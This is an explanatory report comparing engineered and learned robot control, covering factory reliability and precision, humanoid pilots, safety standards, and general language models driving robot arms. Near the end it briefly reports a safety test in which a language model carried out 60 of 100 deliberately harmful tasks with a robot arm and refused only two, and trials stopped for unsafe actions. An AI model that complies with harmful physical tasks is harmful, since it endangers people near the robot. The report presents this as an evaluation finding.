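Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID on 28 table-top tasks, five of them in simulation. π0.5-DROID is a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations from the same kind of robot set-up. TiPToP's developers used no robot demonstrations.

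| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| One object, no clutter | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction needs interpretation | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

On real robots alone, TiPToP succeeded in 70 of 115 trials and π0.5-DROID in 36. TiPToP's success rate was about the same for every type of task, while π0.5-DROID's fell sharply on more complicated tasks. For example, TiPToP sorted blocks by colour in all five trials, and π0.5-DROID never did.

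TiPToP won by a larger margin when its developers ran the trials. On their eight tasks, it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and its competitor in 9. On the 15 tasks that a team at Pennsylvania ran, it succeeded in 42 of 75 and its competitor in 27. Members of the Pennsylvania team co-wrote the paper, but the team hadn't helped to build TiPToP, so the smaller margin in its trials is probably the better guide.

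TiPToP was also usually faster, despite having to plan before it moved. In the simplest cracker task it took an average of 14.9 seconds, including 7 for perception and planning, while π0.5-DROID took 32.2. The learned policy often hovered over an object or tried a grasp several times. The difference shrank on longer tasks, and both systems averaged 31.2 seconds when moving a medicine bottle past an obstacle. These averages cover only successful trials, all of which the developers ran on the real robot.

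TiPToP did worse than the learned policy π0.5-DROID on some tasks. In simulation, it failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while π0.5-DROID succeeded nine times. TiPToP failed mainly because the convex hull it used misrepresents a banana's shape. When the task was to put two red cubes on a plate, TiPToP succeeded in one of five trials and the learned policy in all five, because the policy could try again after a cube slipped.

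### 9,000 simulated trials

A comparison with one rival is weak evidence about learned policies in general, so the developers also entered TiPToP in a public benchmark, *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026). It is built from more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes with 130,000 object models. Policies' scores for picking up objects in these scenes correlate closely with their scores on real robots (0.96, where 1 is perfect).

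TiPToP averaged a 46.1% success rate across nine picking and placing tasks, with 1,000 trials of each. The best learned policy not trained on data from the benchmark's simulators, WALL-OSS-0.5, averaged 41.3%. π0.5-DROID, the policy compared with TiPToP in the robot trials, averaged only 13.6%, so it was far from the strongest available by mid-2026.

The table gives results for five of the nine tasks. The middle column shows the best score by any learned policy that hadn't trained on the simulators' data, which excludes MolmoBot because it had.

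| Simulated task | TiPToP | Best other policy | MolmoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 68.7% | 73.8% | 92.8% |
| Pick up an object, cameras varied | 47.8% | 30.1% | 63.7% |
| Put an object in or on another | 33.2% | 46.0% | not listed |
| Put an object next to another | 38.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Choose a container by its colour | 31.5% | 34.3% | 67.8% |

TiPToP came first among the systems without such training on five of the nine tasks, and lost the other four, including the basic versions of picking and placing. Shen and colleagues say the five it won are those with complex instructions and constraints, but three of them are versions of simply picking something up. TiPToP may have had an advantage with varied cameras because it uses only the wrist camera, whose exact position is known.

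The simulator also gave TiPToP the true depth of every pixel. On a real robot, TiPToP has to estimate depth from two images, so its simulator scores don't include errors from one of its main components. On the other hand, most of the systems it was compared with could use several camera views. The nine tasks also left out opening and closing drawers and doors, which TiPToP can't do, so its average covers only the kinds of tasks it was built for.

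### Tracing failures to a component

In a separate series of 173 trials on their own robot, Shen and colleagues looked for the cause of every failure. TiPToP succeeded 118 times. Of the 55 failures, 31 came from missed or unstable grasps, 13 from wrong object shapes, 6 from the vision-language model and 5 from the planner running out of time.

Modularity helps the developers decide which component to improve. A better planner could have prevented at most 5 of the 55 failures, so they should work on grasping first. They can also replace one component without retraining the others. For example, they tried a network that reconstructs the full shape of objects, including a watering can with a handle, and takes about ten seconds per object.

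Extending the system can be quick as well. Moving TiPToP to a different make of arm took two or three hours when the arm already had a working controller. Adding a whiteboard-wiping skill took less than a day. The developers wrote a new action, its conditions and a routine for the strokes, and the planner could then combine wiping with picking up the eraser and tidying other objects. A skill such as folding a shirt would be much harder to add this way, because someone would have to write the routine for handling the cloth.

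The same design causes many of the failures. A robot that doesn't look again can't detect that a packet has slipped out of its gripper. π0.5 can, and it tries again. Kim and colleagues report that in successful simulated picking trials, it grasped and released an average of 2.65 times before succeeding. TiPToP also needs a calibrated camera and a starting pose from which every relevant object is at least partly visible, because its planner can't account for objects hidden from the camera.

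Planning systems don't have to execute open-loop, though. The developers could rerun perception and planning after every pick and place, which they consider the most direct improvement. This would add several seconds each time, and the robot still couldn't react while its fingers are closing.

### Scarce robot data or large perception models

TiPToP's results can be interpreted to mean that engineered systems still outperform learned ones where robot data are scarce. Its rival, trained on 350 hours of demonstrations, matched it at moving a single object but not at tasks with several steps. MolmoBot, which had plenty of relevant simulated data, beat TiPToP on seven of the eight tasks for which the published table lists its score. These results are consistent with a crossover point, an amount of relevant data above which learned systems do better. But MolmoBot had trained on the same kind of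 scenes as the test, so its scores may not carry over to other kitchens.

The other interpretation is that TiPToP wins because its perception models learned from huge datasets. Early planning robots needed people to describe their world by hand. TiPToP gets depth, outlines, grasps and goals from trained networks, and could not handle an unfamiliar table without them. Its developers say it uses no robot data, but this is true only in the sense that they didn't have to collect any themselves. TiPToP uses Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, which *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists among models trained on large amounts of robot-related data.

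Large-scale perception can't fully explain TiPToP's lead, because π0.5 also starts from a network pretrained on images and text. TiPToP adds an explicit goal and a search for a way to reach it. Shen and colleagues didn't test how much of the lead would remain if the learned policy were given the same goal and the same marked objects. Earlier results suggest that some of it would disappear, since an object detector greatly improved SPOC, and the vision-language-action model did much better once researchers steered it towards a chosen target. But marking the right object wouldn't be enough for a policy to work out that it must move the Sprite can first, so the planner probably accounts for more of the lead on tasks with several steps.

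Both interpretations are compatible with Sutton's argument, since he recommends search as well as learning. TiPToP fits his argument worst where people simplified it by hand, such as by using convex hulls, a single look at the table and a short list of actions. These simplifications also cause many of its failures and most of its limits.

Shen and colleagues expect to replace some of these parts with learned skills, so that the planner decides what to do and a policy handles the contact. Two recent systems try versions of this. In one, *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a policy trained in simulation receives a geometric description of the scene but chooses its movements 20 times a second. It succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials, including two in which it missed its first grasp. Such a miss would have ended a TiPToP trial.

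*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tests a language-model agent that plans and places objects through code but calls a learned policy to grasp them. On a real robot, the agent succeeded in 29 of 45 trials and the learned policy alone in 24. The agent solved ten layouts that the policy failed and failed five that the policy solved, a difference that could easily be chance. In simulation, the corresponding counts were ten and two, which is stronger evidence that the planning helped.

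## Factory work that demands precision and reliability

The planning agent in *SO-101 Bench* failed 16 of its 45 attempts on a real robot. At one attempt every ten seconds, an assembly line with that failure rate would stop about twice a minute. Factories need far more reliable machines, and they already have millions of them. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and that annual installations rose 11% to more than 600,000. The figures cover industrial robots of every kind, and almost all of these robots presumably run engineered programs.

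### How a conventional arm achieves precision

A typical industrial arm welds, paints or moves parts inside a workcell, a fenced area where everything has a set place. A technician steers the arm to each position the job requires and stores the joint angles. The arm then returns to those angles thousands of times a day.

This method depends on repeatability, which is how closely the arm comes back to the same point. The international test standard, ISO 9283, has the arm visit a point 30 times and calculates

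$$RP = \bar{l} + 3S_l$$

where *l̄* is the average distance of the visits from their common centre and *S*_l is the standard deviation of those distances. Many mid-sized arms achieve a few hundredths of a millimetre. They are often much less accurate at reaching a position that someone has typed in as coordinates, but a technician who teaches the position by hand avoids that problem.

The workcell supplies the rest of the precision. Fixtures hold each part in the same position every time, and bevelled edges guide one part into another. For tight fits, engineers can use impedance control, which makes the gripper behave as if springs connected it to its target:

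$$\mathbf{F} = K(\mathbf{x}_d - \mathbf{x}) - D\dot{\mathbf{x}}$$

Here **x**_d is the target position, **x** the actual position, *K* the stiffness and *D* the damping. With a sideways stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a peg 1 mm off centre pushes against the hole's edge with only 1 newton, so it can slide in instead of jamming.

More data mainly helps a policy cope with variation, such as new objects, rooms and lighting, and a good workcell has hardly any. If an engineered cell fails once in 100,000 cycles, a learned system would need 10²⁰ hours of data to match it, assuming the exponent of 0.25 from the earlier crossover example. That figure is not a forecast, but it shows how little prospect a learned system has of matching an engineered one where nothing varies.

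This reliability requires preparation. A new product can need new fixtures and programs, which are worthwhile if the factory makes the same part for years. They are much less worthwhile if parts change every month or arrive loose in a bin, so people still do a lot of the work in those cases.

### Reliability over many steps

If every step of an *n*-step job must succeed, and each does so with probability *p*, the job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With a 99% chance of success per step, a 100-step job succeeds only about 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 99.99% chance per step.

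A short job has the same problem if the robot repeats it all day. A robot that completes one cycle every ten seconds runs 8,640 cycles in 24 hours, so even with a 99.9% success rate it fails about nine times a day. The 99% success rate that Generalist claims for GEN-1 would mean about 86 failures a day.

A robot that can notice a failure and try again is more likely to finish a long job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the robot gets one independent retry, the chance of failing a step twice is one in 10,000, and a 100-step job succeeds 99% of the time instead of 37%. Closed-loop policies that retry are therefore better suited to long jobs than their success rate per attempt suggests. But retries aren't independent in practice, because whatever caused the first failure is often still there, and retrying can't undo damage such as a bent pin or a scratched door.

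### How much data precision costs

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations a cloned policy needs as the tolerance of a task shrinks. They trained more than 100 diffusion policies for a simulated arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, using datasets of, for example, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations.

The experiments used three tasks. In one, the arm puts a square peg into a square hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm. In another, it stacks two slender blocks that are 8 to 20 mm wide. In the third, it rolls a ball through a distant circle with a radius of 35 to 200 mm. A hand-written program that knew every object's exact position demonstrated the first two tasks, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning demonstrated the third.

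For a given tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, as the crossover model assumes. But the exponent depended heavily on the tolerance. With a clearance of 10 mm, it was 0.72, so halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With a clearance of 4 mm, it was 0.19, so halving the failure rate took about 38 times as many.

Xu and colleagues then related the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a chosen success rate to the tolerance *P*:

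$$\log_2 N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

The constants *m* and *n* depend on the task and the success rate, while *c* is a limit that depends on the task and the robot system. As *P* approaches *c*, the required data grows without bound. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its fitted values agree with each other only if the base is 2.) For the peg, *c* is 2.35 mm, and the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

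| Clearance | 50% success | 70% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 730 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 1,700 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 9,400 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 100,000 | 28 million |

Going from 10 mm to 5 mm multiplies the data needed for 90% success by more than 100, and going from 5 mm to 4 mm multiplies it by about 90.

The larger numbers in the table are extrapolations far beyond the training datasets. For stacking 8 mm blocks with 70% success, the same formula gives about 50 billion demonstrations, which is best taken to mean that cloning won't reach that success rate. The very close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve covers only five or six tolerances, its points come from the earlier power-law fits instead of direct measurements, and each combination of tolerance and dataset size had just one training run. There is good evidence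 that success gets much harder to achieve as tolerances tighten, but not for the exact formula.

Removing the wrist camera raised the limit *c* from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, while varying only the objects' positions, and not their orientations and sizes, lowered it to 1.00 mm. Fixtures similarly reduce variation in a real workcell, so the engineering that makes conventional arms precise should also help a learned policy.

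The choice of demonstrations also affected precision. The original program realigned the peg twice at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance. Another program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. The researchers trained a policy on just the second program's successful attempts, which lowered *c* to 1.27 mm. They explain that the original program's realignments were ambiguous, because similar camera images could lead to different movements.

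Even 1 mm is loose by industrial standards. But the experiments were all in simulation, and the policies had no force sensors and all learned by behaviour cloning. A robot that can detect contact with the edge of the hole, or learn by trial and error, may not face the same limit.

### Learning from practice

Practice on real robots has already produced better results than the formula predicts. In the 2024 reinforcement learning work by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, which Cadene and colleagues cited, a robot pushed a memory module into a computer's motherboard, a task that requires much finer positioning than the simulated peg. An impedance controller kept the contact gentle as the robot carried out the policy's commands.

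Physical Intelligence has also used practice to train a large vision-language-action model. Its π\*0.6, from November 2025, learned from demonstrations, from its own attempts and from corrections by people who took over when it went wrong. A second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until the job was done, with a large penalty for failure. If every step costs 1, the value *V* of an observation *o* is minus the expected number of steps left, and the training program can score a stretch of *k* steps by its advantage:

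$$A_t = -k + V(o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 100 steps to go, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' progress in ten, so the advantage is +10. If the prediction has fallen only to 95, the advantage is −5. The program uses this score to label each stretch of movement as good or bad, then trains the policy on all of them, with their labels. When the robot is working, the policy receives the "good" label as part of its input. Unlike plain behaviour cloning, this lets the policy learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

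On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and others folded laundry in an unfamiliar home and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. Running all day is closer to what a factory needs than scoring well over 20 trials. But halving the failures of a robot that succeeds 80% of the time raises its success rate only to 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes seven more halvings.

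In 2026, the company followed this with RL Token, which trains a small additional network by reinforcement learning on the most delicate part of a job, such as pushing in an Ethernet plug or driving a screw. It made that part up to three times faster after at most a few hours of practice. The method needs little training for each factory job because much of the general policy stays the same, but someone has to choose the delicate part and arrange the practice.

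Rhoda AI, a start-up that announced $450 million of funding in 2026, expects web video to supply much of the missing experience. According to The Robot Report, its model treats robot control as video generation. The model, trained on internet-scale video, predicts how the scene should develop, and the robot acts to make that happen. The robot keeps checking its cameras as it works, so it can adapt when a part is out of place. This addresses the variation that conventional arms handle badly. It is less obvious that web video can help with a tight fit, because Brooks's objection about touch applies and video seldom shows sub-millimetre errors.

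### Humanoids at BMW

The longest of the recent factory trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02, picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Salvador reports that over ten months it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

Figure's robot handled three parts per car and averaged 72 parts an hour, or 150 seconds per car. It operated for 1,250 hours over ten months, just under six hours per weekday. Figure reported a target of 84 seconds per cycle, so the robot's average was nearly twice the target, although its operating hours may include time spent waiting for the line. Conventional arms then welded the parts.

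Figure also aimed to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, with no human intervention. BMW's totals don't show how often the robot met those targets. At 99% accuracy, the robot would have misplaced about 900 parts over the pilot. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a sensor detects each one before welding starts.

The totals also don't include the cost of doing the job with a conventional arm. An arm with a suitable gripper can load sheet metal, and BMW had to adapt its plant for the humanoid anyway, with extra safety barriers, partitions and better 5G coverage. BMW presents humanoids as a complement to existing automation. That seems right for this job, in which the humanoid handled the less orderly part of the process and the engineered arms did the part that had to be exact.

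### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the model's trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid, made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A second model, Gemini Robotics-ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

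The robot succeeded 96% of the time, a strong result for a large trained network handling loose parts in a working car plant, and a clear advance on the previous generation. When Gemini Robotics 2 came out, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that DeepMind's own figures showed robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, says the companies haven't disclosed how many trials they ran, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. The strength of the result depends on these numbers. With 48 successes in 50 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 86% to more than 99%. With 960 in 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. The strength of the result also depends on whether a success means one bracket or a whole container. If it means one bracket, and a container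 holds ten, the robot fills only about two thirds of the containers without a mistake.

At the BMW robot's pace of 72 parts an hour, a 96% success rate would mean about three failures an hour. If a worker took two minutes to fix each one, one person could look after roughly ten robots, and that person's wages might well be worth paying. But the same success rate would be far too low if each failure stopped the line or put the wrong bracket in a car. The robot's usefulness therefore depends as much on how the factory catches mistakes as on the policy's success rate.

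Mercedes-Benz and Google call the project a proof of concept. The policy also needed post-training. According to STAR Market Daily, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of it had improved performance significantly, and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. Assembly Magazine reports that Mercedes-Benz employees had taught earlier Apollo robots by teleoperation, and that the carmaker has invested in Apptronik. A few weeks is still fast compared with designing a new workcell, and the speed with which learned policies can be adapted to new jobs may be a bigger advantage in factories than their success rate.

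Testing a conventional engineered system on the same brackets, with the same time limit, would have been a fair way to find out whether learning added anything here besides flexibility. A carmaker has exact computer models of its own parts, and matching camera data to such models is an established way to pick parts from a bin. In the Dex-Net experiments, the engineered system did slightly better than the network on objects for which both had computer models.

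### What safety standards require

A robot also has to be safe for the people around it, and a high success rate doesn't establish that. An arm that succeeds on 96% of brackets could still swing hard enough to hurt someone during the other 4%.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It covers both the robot and the finished installation, because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. The company that builds the installation must list the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them with measures such as fences, emergency stops and limits on speed or force. Each safety function must also be reliable enough for the risk it controls. A common requirement is performance level d, which allows at most about one dangerous failure per million hours.

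Engineers can show that a simple safety circuit is reliable because they know how often its components fail and can check what happens after each fault. Those methods don't work for a network with billions of weights, because nobody can list the ways it might fail or specify exactly which camera images contain a person. Mathematical methods can prove some properties of small networks, such as that a slight change to an input won't change the output, but they can't prove that a robot controlled from video by a large model will never hit anyone.

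The alternative is testing. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, and failures occur at random at a constant rate, that rate is below about 3/*T* with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million hours takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous work by one robot. The 1,250 hours at BMW, even if they included no dangerous failures, could only show a rate below about one in 400 hours. A thousand robots could finish the test in four months of continuous work, but the result might not hold after the network is retrained. Waymo could support its safety claims with hundreds of millions of driverless miles, but no maker of factory humanoids has a comparable record.

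### An engineered safety layer

Developers can avoid most of this problem by relying on a separate, simple system for safety instead of the network. This system monitors the robot and can slow or stop it, whatever the policy commands. Google DeepMind (2025) proposed this kind of layered approach for the first Gemini Robotics models, with conventional controllers under the model that avoid collisions and limit contact forces.

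One common method uses laser scanners to keep a minimum distance between the robot and any person. In simplified form, the rule is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C$$

where *v*_h is the person's walking speed, *v*_r is the robot's speed towards the person, *t*_r is the time the system needs to react, *t*_s is the time the robot needs to stop, *B* is how far it moves while stopping, and *C* allows for measurement errors and outstretched arms. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the arm moves at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, and the arm stops in 0.3 s over 15 cm, then with an allowance of 30 cm the distance is about 1.2 metres.

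Like Mobileye's rule for following another car, this safety rule applies equally to learned and engineered controllers. Inspectors can check the scanner, the brakes and the arithmetic without understanding the network. The network's mistakes then waste time and spoil parts instead of injuring people, and a factory can weigh those losses against the savings.

The safety layer covers only the hazards that engineers have specified. It can stop an arm that moves too fast near a person, but it doesn't detect that the robot is about to put a heavy casting on the edge of a shelf, or has fitted the wrong bracket to a brake line. Developers want the large models to handle such cases. Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses guided reasoning to behave more safely around people and obstacles. This may prevent accidents that no scanner could, but relying on it as a safety function brings back the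 verification problem.

Humanoids are also harder to make safe with a stop button. An arm bolted to the floor is safe once its brakes engage, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance. Meanwhile, factories can put barriers around the robot, as BMW did. This is sensible, but it weakens the main argument for humanoids, which is that they can work in spaces designed for people without the spaces being rebuilt.

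## General-purpose language models controlling robots

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model in the Mercedes-Benz trial, to control robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as a general model for programming, science and office work, but within weeks researchers were using it to control robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth painting was very good. If such a model can control robots without the thousands of hours of recordings that robot companies collect, a general method may soon overtake specialised robot learning.

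### From choosing skills to setting gripper positions

In April 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to control a robot indirectly. Given a request to clean up a spill, the model could suggest finding a rag and taking it to the spill, because it had learned from text what rags are for. SayCan combined such suggestions with estimates of which skills the robot could carry out from where it was, and separate software produced the movements. The model could only direct the robot to use skills on an existing list.

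Williams explains that producing the movements turned out to be the harder problem. In 2023 Google addressed it with RT-2, a vision-language-action model that outputs gripper movements directly. Even on four AI chips outside the robot, its largest version produced only one to three commands a second. Astra can also specify gripper positions, but its users don't have to train it on robot demonstrations first.

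A language model can control a robot at different levels of detail. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Most experiments with Astra use an intermediate level, where the model sets targets for the gripper and conventional software moves the joints.

### One control cycle

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, describes this arrangement for a simulated two-armed robot. When the task is to hang a mug on a peg, for example, a program sends Astra images from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, along with the joint angles and the pose of each gripper. It doesn't send depth measurements or the mug's position, so Astra has to judge distances from the images.

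Astra then reasons in text about the next movement, and it can also run small programs. For each arm, it outputs a target position in metres, a target orientation, and a command to open or close the gripper. The target pose can be at most 5 cm and about 20 degrees from the gripper's current pose.

Ordinary inverse kinematics software converts the target into joint angles. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-Harness*, whose system also uses Astra, write this step as

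$$\mathbf{q}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{q} \in Q} D\big(\mathrm{FK}(\mathbf{q}),\, X\big)$$

where *X* is the target pose, FK(**q**) is the pose the gripper would have at joint angles **q**, and *D* measures the difference between two poses. The set *Q* contains only joint angles that respect the arm's limits and avoid collisions. A controller moves the arm, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again. With a limit of 5 cm per target, moving a gripper 40 cm takes at least eight cycles.

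Astra can correct mistakes because it gets new pictures after every movement, whereas TiPToP looks at the table only once. But Astra can misread the pictures. During one attempt to hang up mugs, a handle overlapped the peg in the head camera's image, and Astra took this as evidence that the mug was hanging, when in fact the mug ended up on the table.

### Scores in simulation

*RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a benchmark that now has 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, which test abilities such as precision, memory and completing long jobs. Astra briefly ranked first on its public leaderboard, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. According to an early evaluation that Cai and colleagues cite, other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials.

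The early results varied greatly by task. Astra succeeded 68% of the time at both pushing a T-shaped block into place and solving a number-arranging puzzle, compared with 5% and 15% for Awomo-0.5, a dedicated robot model. But Awomo-0.5 succeeded 64% of the time at pouring liquid into a cup, compared with 8% for Astra, and 19% of the time at hanging up mugs, which Astra never did. Astra seems to have done best on tasks that required reasoning and could be done in small, separate steps.

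Cai and colleagues then tested Astra on 12 benchmarks with two kinds of help. Where a benchmark supplied training demonstrations, Astra used them beforehand to write instructions, example movements and small programs that it could consult during the test. Its weights didn't change. The researchers also let most attempts run for up to ten times the normal number of steps.

| Simulated benchmark | Best published robot policy | Astra, normal limit | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
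|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, altered table-top scenes | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long, long chains of skills | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| DexJoCo, tasks for dexterous hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboDojo | 29.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex, two dexterous hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR, household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | not tested |

Giving Astra demonstrations was fair because the dedicated policies also trained on demonstrations, but the extra steps gave it an advantage over the published policies, which had only the normal number. When limited to the normal number of steps, Astra roughly matched the best dedicated policies on RoboDojo and Bench2Dex and did much better on the other four benchmarks. On LIBERO-Ultra-Long, Astra also received the positions of the objects, which a robot in a kitchen would have to work out itself.

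Astra did less well when the demonstrations didn't match the test. In RoboDojo, its success rate was lowest on the eight tasks that need familiar skills in new contexts. On the RoboLab benchmark, which supplies no training demonstrations, Astra reached 57.1% with the normal limit, still above the best published policy's 42.9%.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of language models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The company ran it in November, after trying language models on physical robot arms in October. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times in different scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten attempts in new scenes.

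GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. All the other models also succeeded at the walking task every time.

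Some ordinary chores were too hard for all the models. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack in total, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any items in the washing machine. A score of 61 out of 100 therefore means that the robot does some jobs every time and others hardly ever, not that it can do most household jobs fairly well.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. The odds that a model with rating *R*₁ outscores one with rating *R*₂ on the same benchmark are

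$$10^{(R_1 - R_2)/400}$$

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. GPT-6.2 Astra led π0, a model from 2024, by about 800 points, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 in its favour but doesn't mean that it completes 100 times as many tasks. The growth of the lead is more informative than its size. The best model's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September. Most of the recent jump came from language models.

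### Results on physical robots

XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tests models on physical two-armed robots with Ember-0, a benchmark of 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With about 480 trials for each model, chance can't explain the difference. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No earlier model had done either on this benchmark, despite 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

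Cai and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on eight physical robots, including single arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Instead of demonstrations, the model received information written by a person, such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules. Attempts could usually last up to an hour.

| Task on physical robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
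| Folding cloth with one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

If Astra's true success rate at inserting plugs were 30%, it would fail 11 times in a row only about 2% of the time. Inserting a plug requires sub-centimetre precision, but a box can be placed a centimetre off and still count as a success. Astra's weights stayed the same, whereas Physical Intelligence made progress on this kind of task by letting its robots practise, which changes the policy's weights.

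Physical robots also limit how often a model can try again. Two of three attempts to insert a plug with one arm ended in a collision fault from which Astra couldn't recover. Repeated grasping heated a robot hand to 62 °C, and an overheating torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. In simulation, the extra steps that raised the RoboDojo score from 27.6% to 81.9% caused no wear or danger. Cai and colleagues also cite an early evaluation in which researchers had to stop the real-robot trials because of unsafe actions, and a safety test in which Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful tasks with a robot arm and refused two.

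In one physical experiment, Astra controlled a two-armed robot that had to put a flower in a vase, but the camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the vase's mouth. Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera showed the mouth, then inserted the flower. Cai and colleagues point out that human operators rarely demonstrate this use of the free arm, because they watch the robot with their own eyes. The result supports Sutton's view that demonstrations can limit what a robot learns, though it is only one example.

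### Time and cost per task

A successful attempt can be too slow and expensive to be useful. The simulation costs in the table use Cai and colleagues' rule of thumb that a million tokens cost about one dollar, because most are cheap repeated input. The table excludes the time and tokens that Astra spent studying demonstrations. The last row comes from Playground.

| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
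| LIBERO-Long++, short chains of skills, simulated | 53 minutes | about $1 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long, simulated | 111 minutes | about $9 |
| Hanging mugs in RoboDojo with up to ten times the steps, simulated | 339 minutes | about $59 |
| Hardest RoboDojo tasks on real robots, per completed task | about 30 minutes | about $115 |

Astra succeeded in four of five attempts to hang up the mugs, but the average attempt took more than five and a half hours. It spent very little of this time moving the robot. RoboDojo's normal step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, for which Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. When it controlled a physical Unitree G1, it spent about 90% of each run computing what to do.

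The time and cost figures for each task completed on real robots include failed attempts. The best language model completed only about one in ten of these tasks, so a single attempt probably takes around three minutes and costs roughly $11. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for a year, the success rate will reach about 90% and a completed task will take three minutes and cost $12, purely because fewer attempts fail. That is a long way to extend a trend based on three months. A completed task now costs $115, as much as almost four hours of work by a person paid $30 an hour.

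The delay before each action may be harder to reduce than the price. In XDOF's tests, the average delay fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. A vision-language-action model that issues 15 commands a second sends about 150 in 10 seconds. A delay of that length is acceptable when the robot is deciding where to put a box, but it is too long for the robot to catch a slipping glass.

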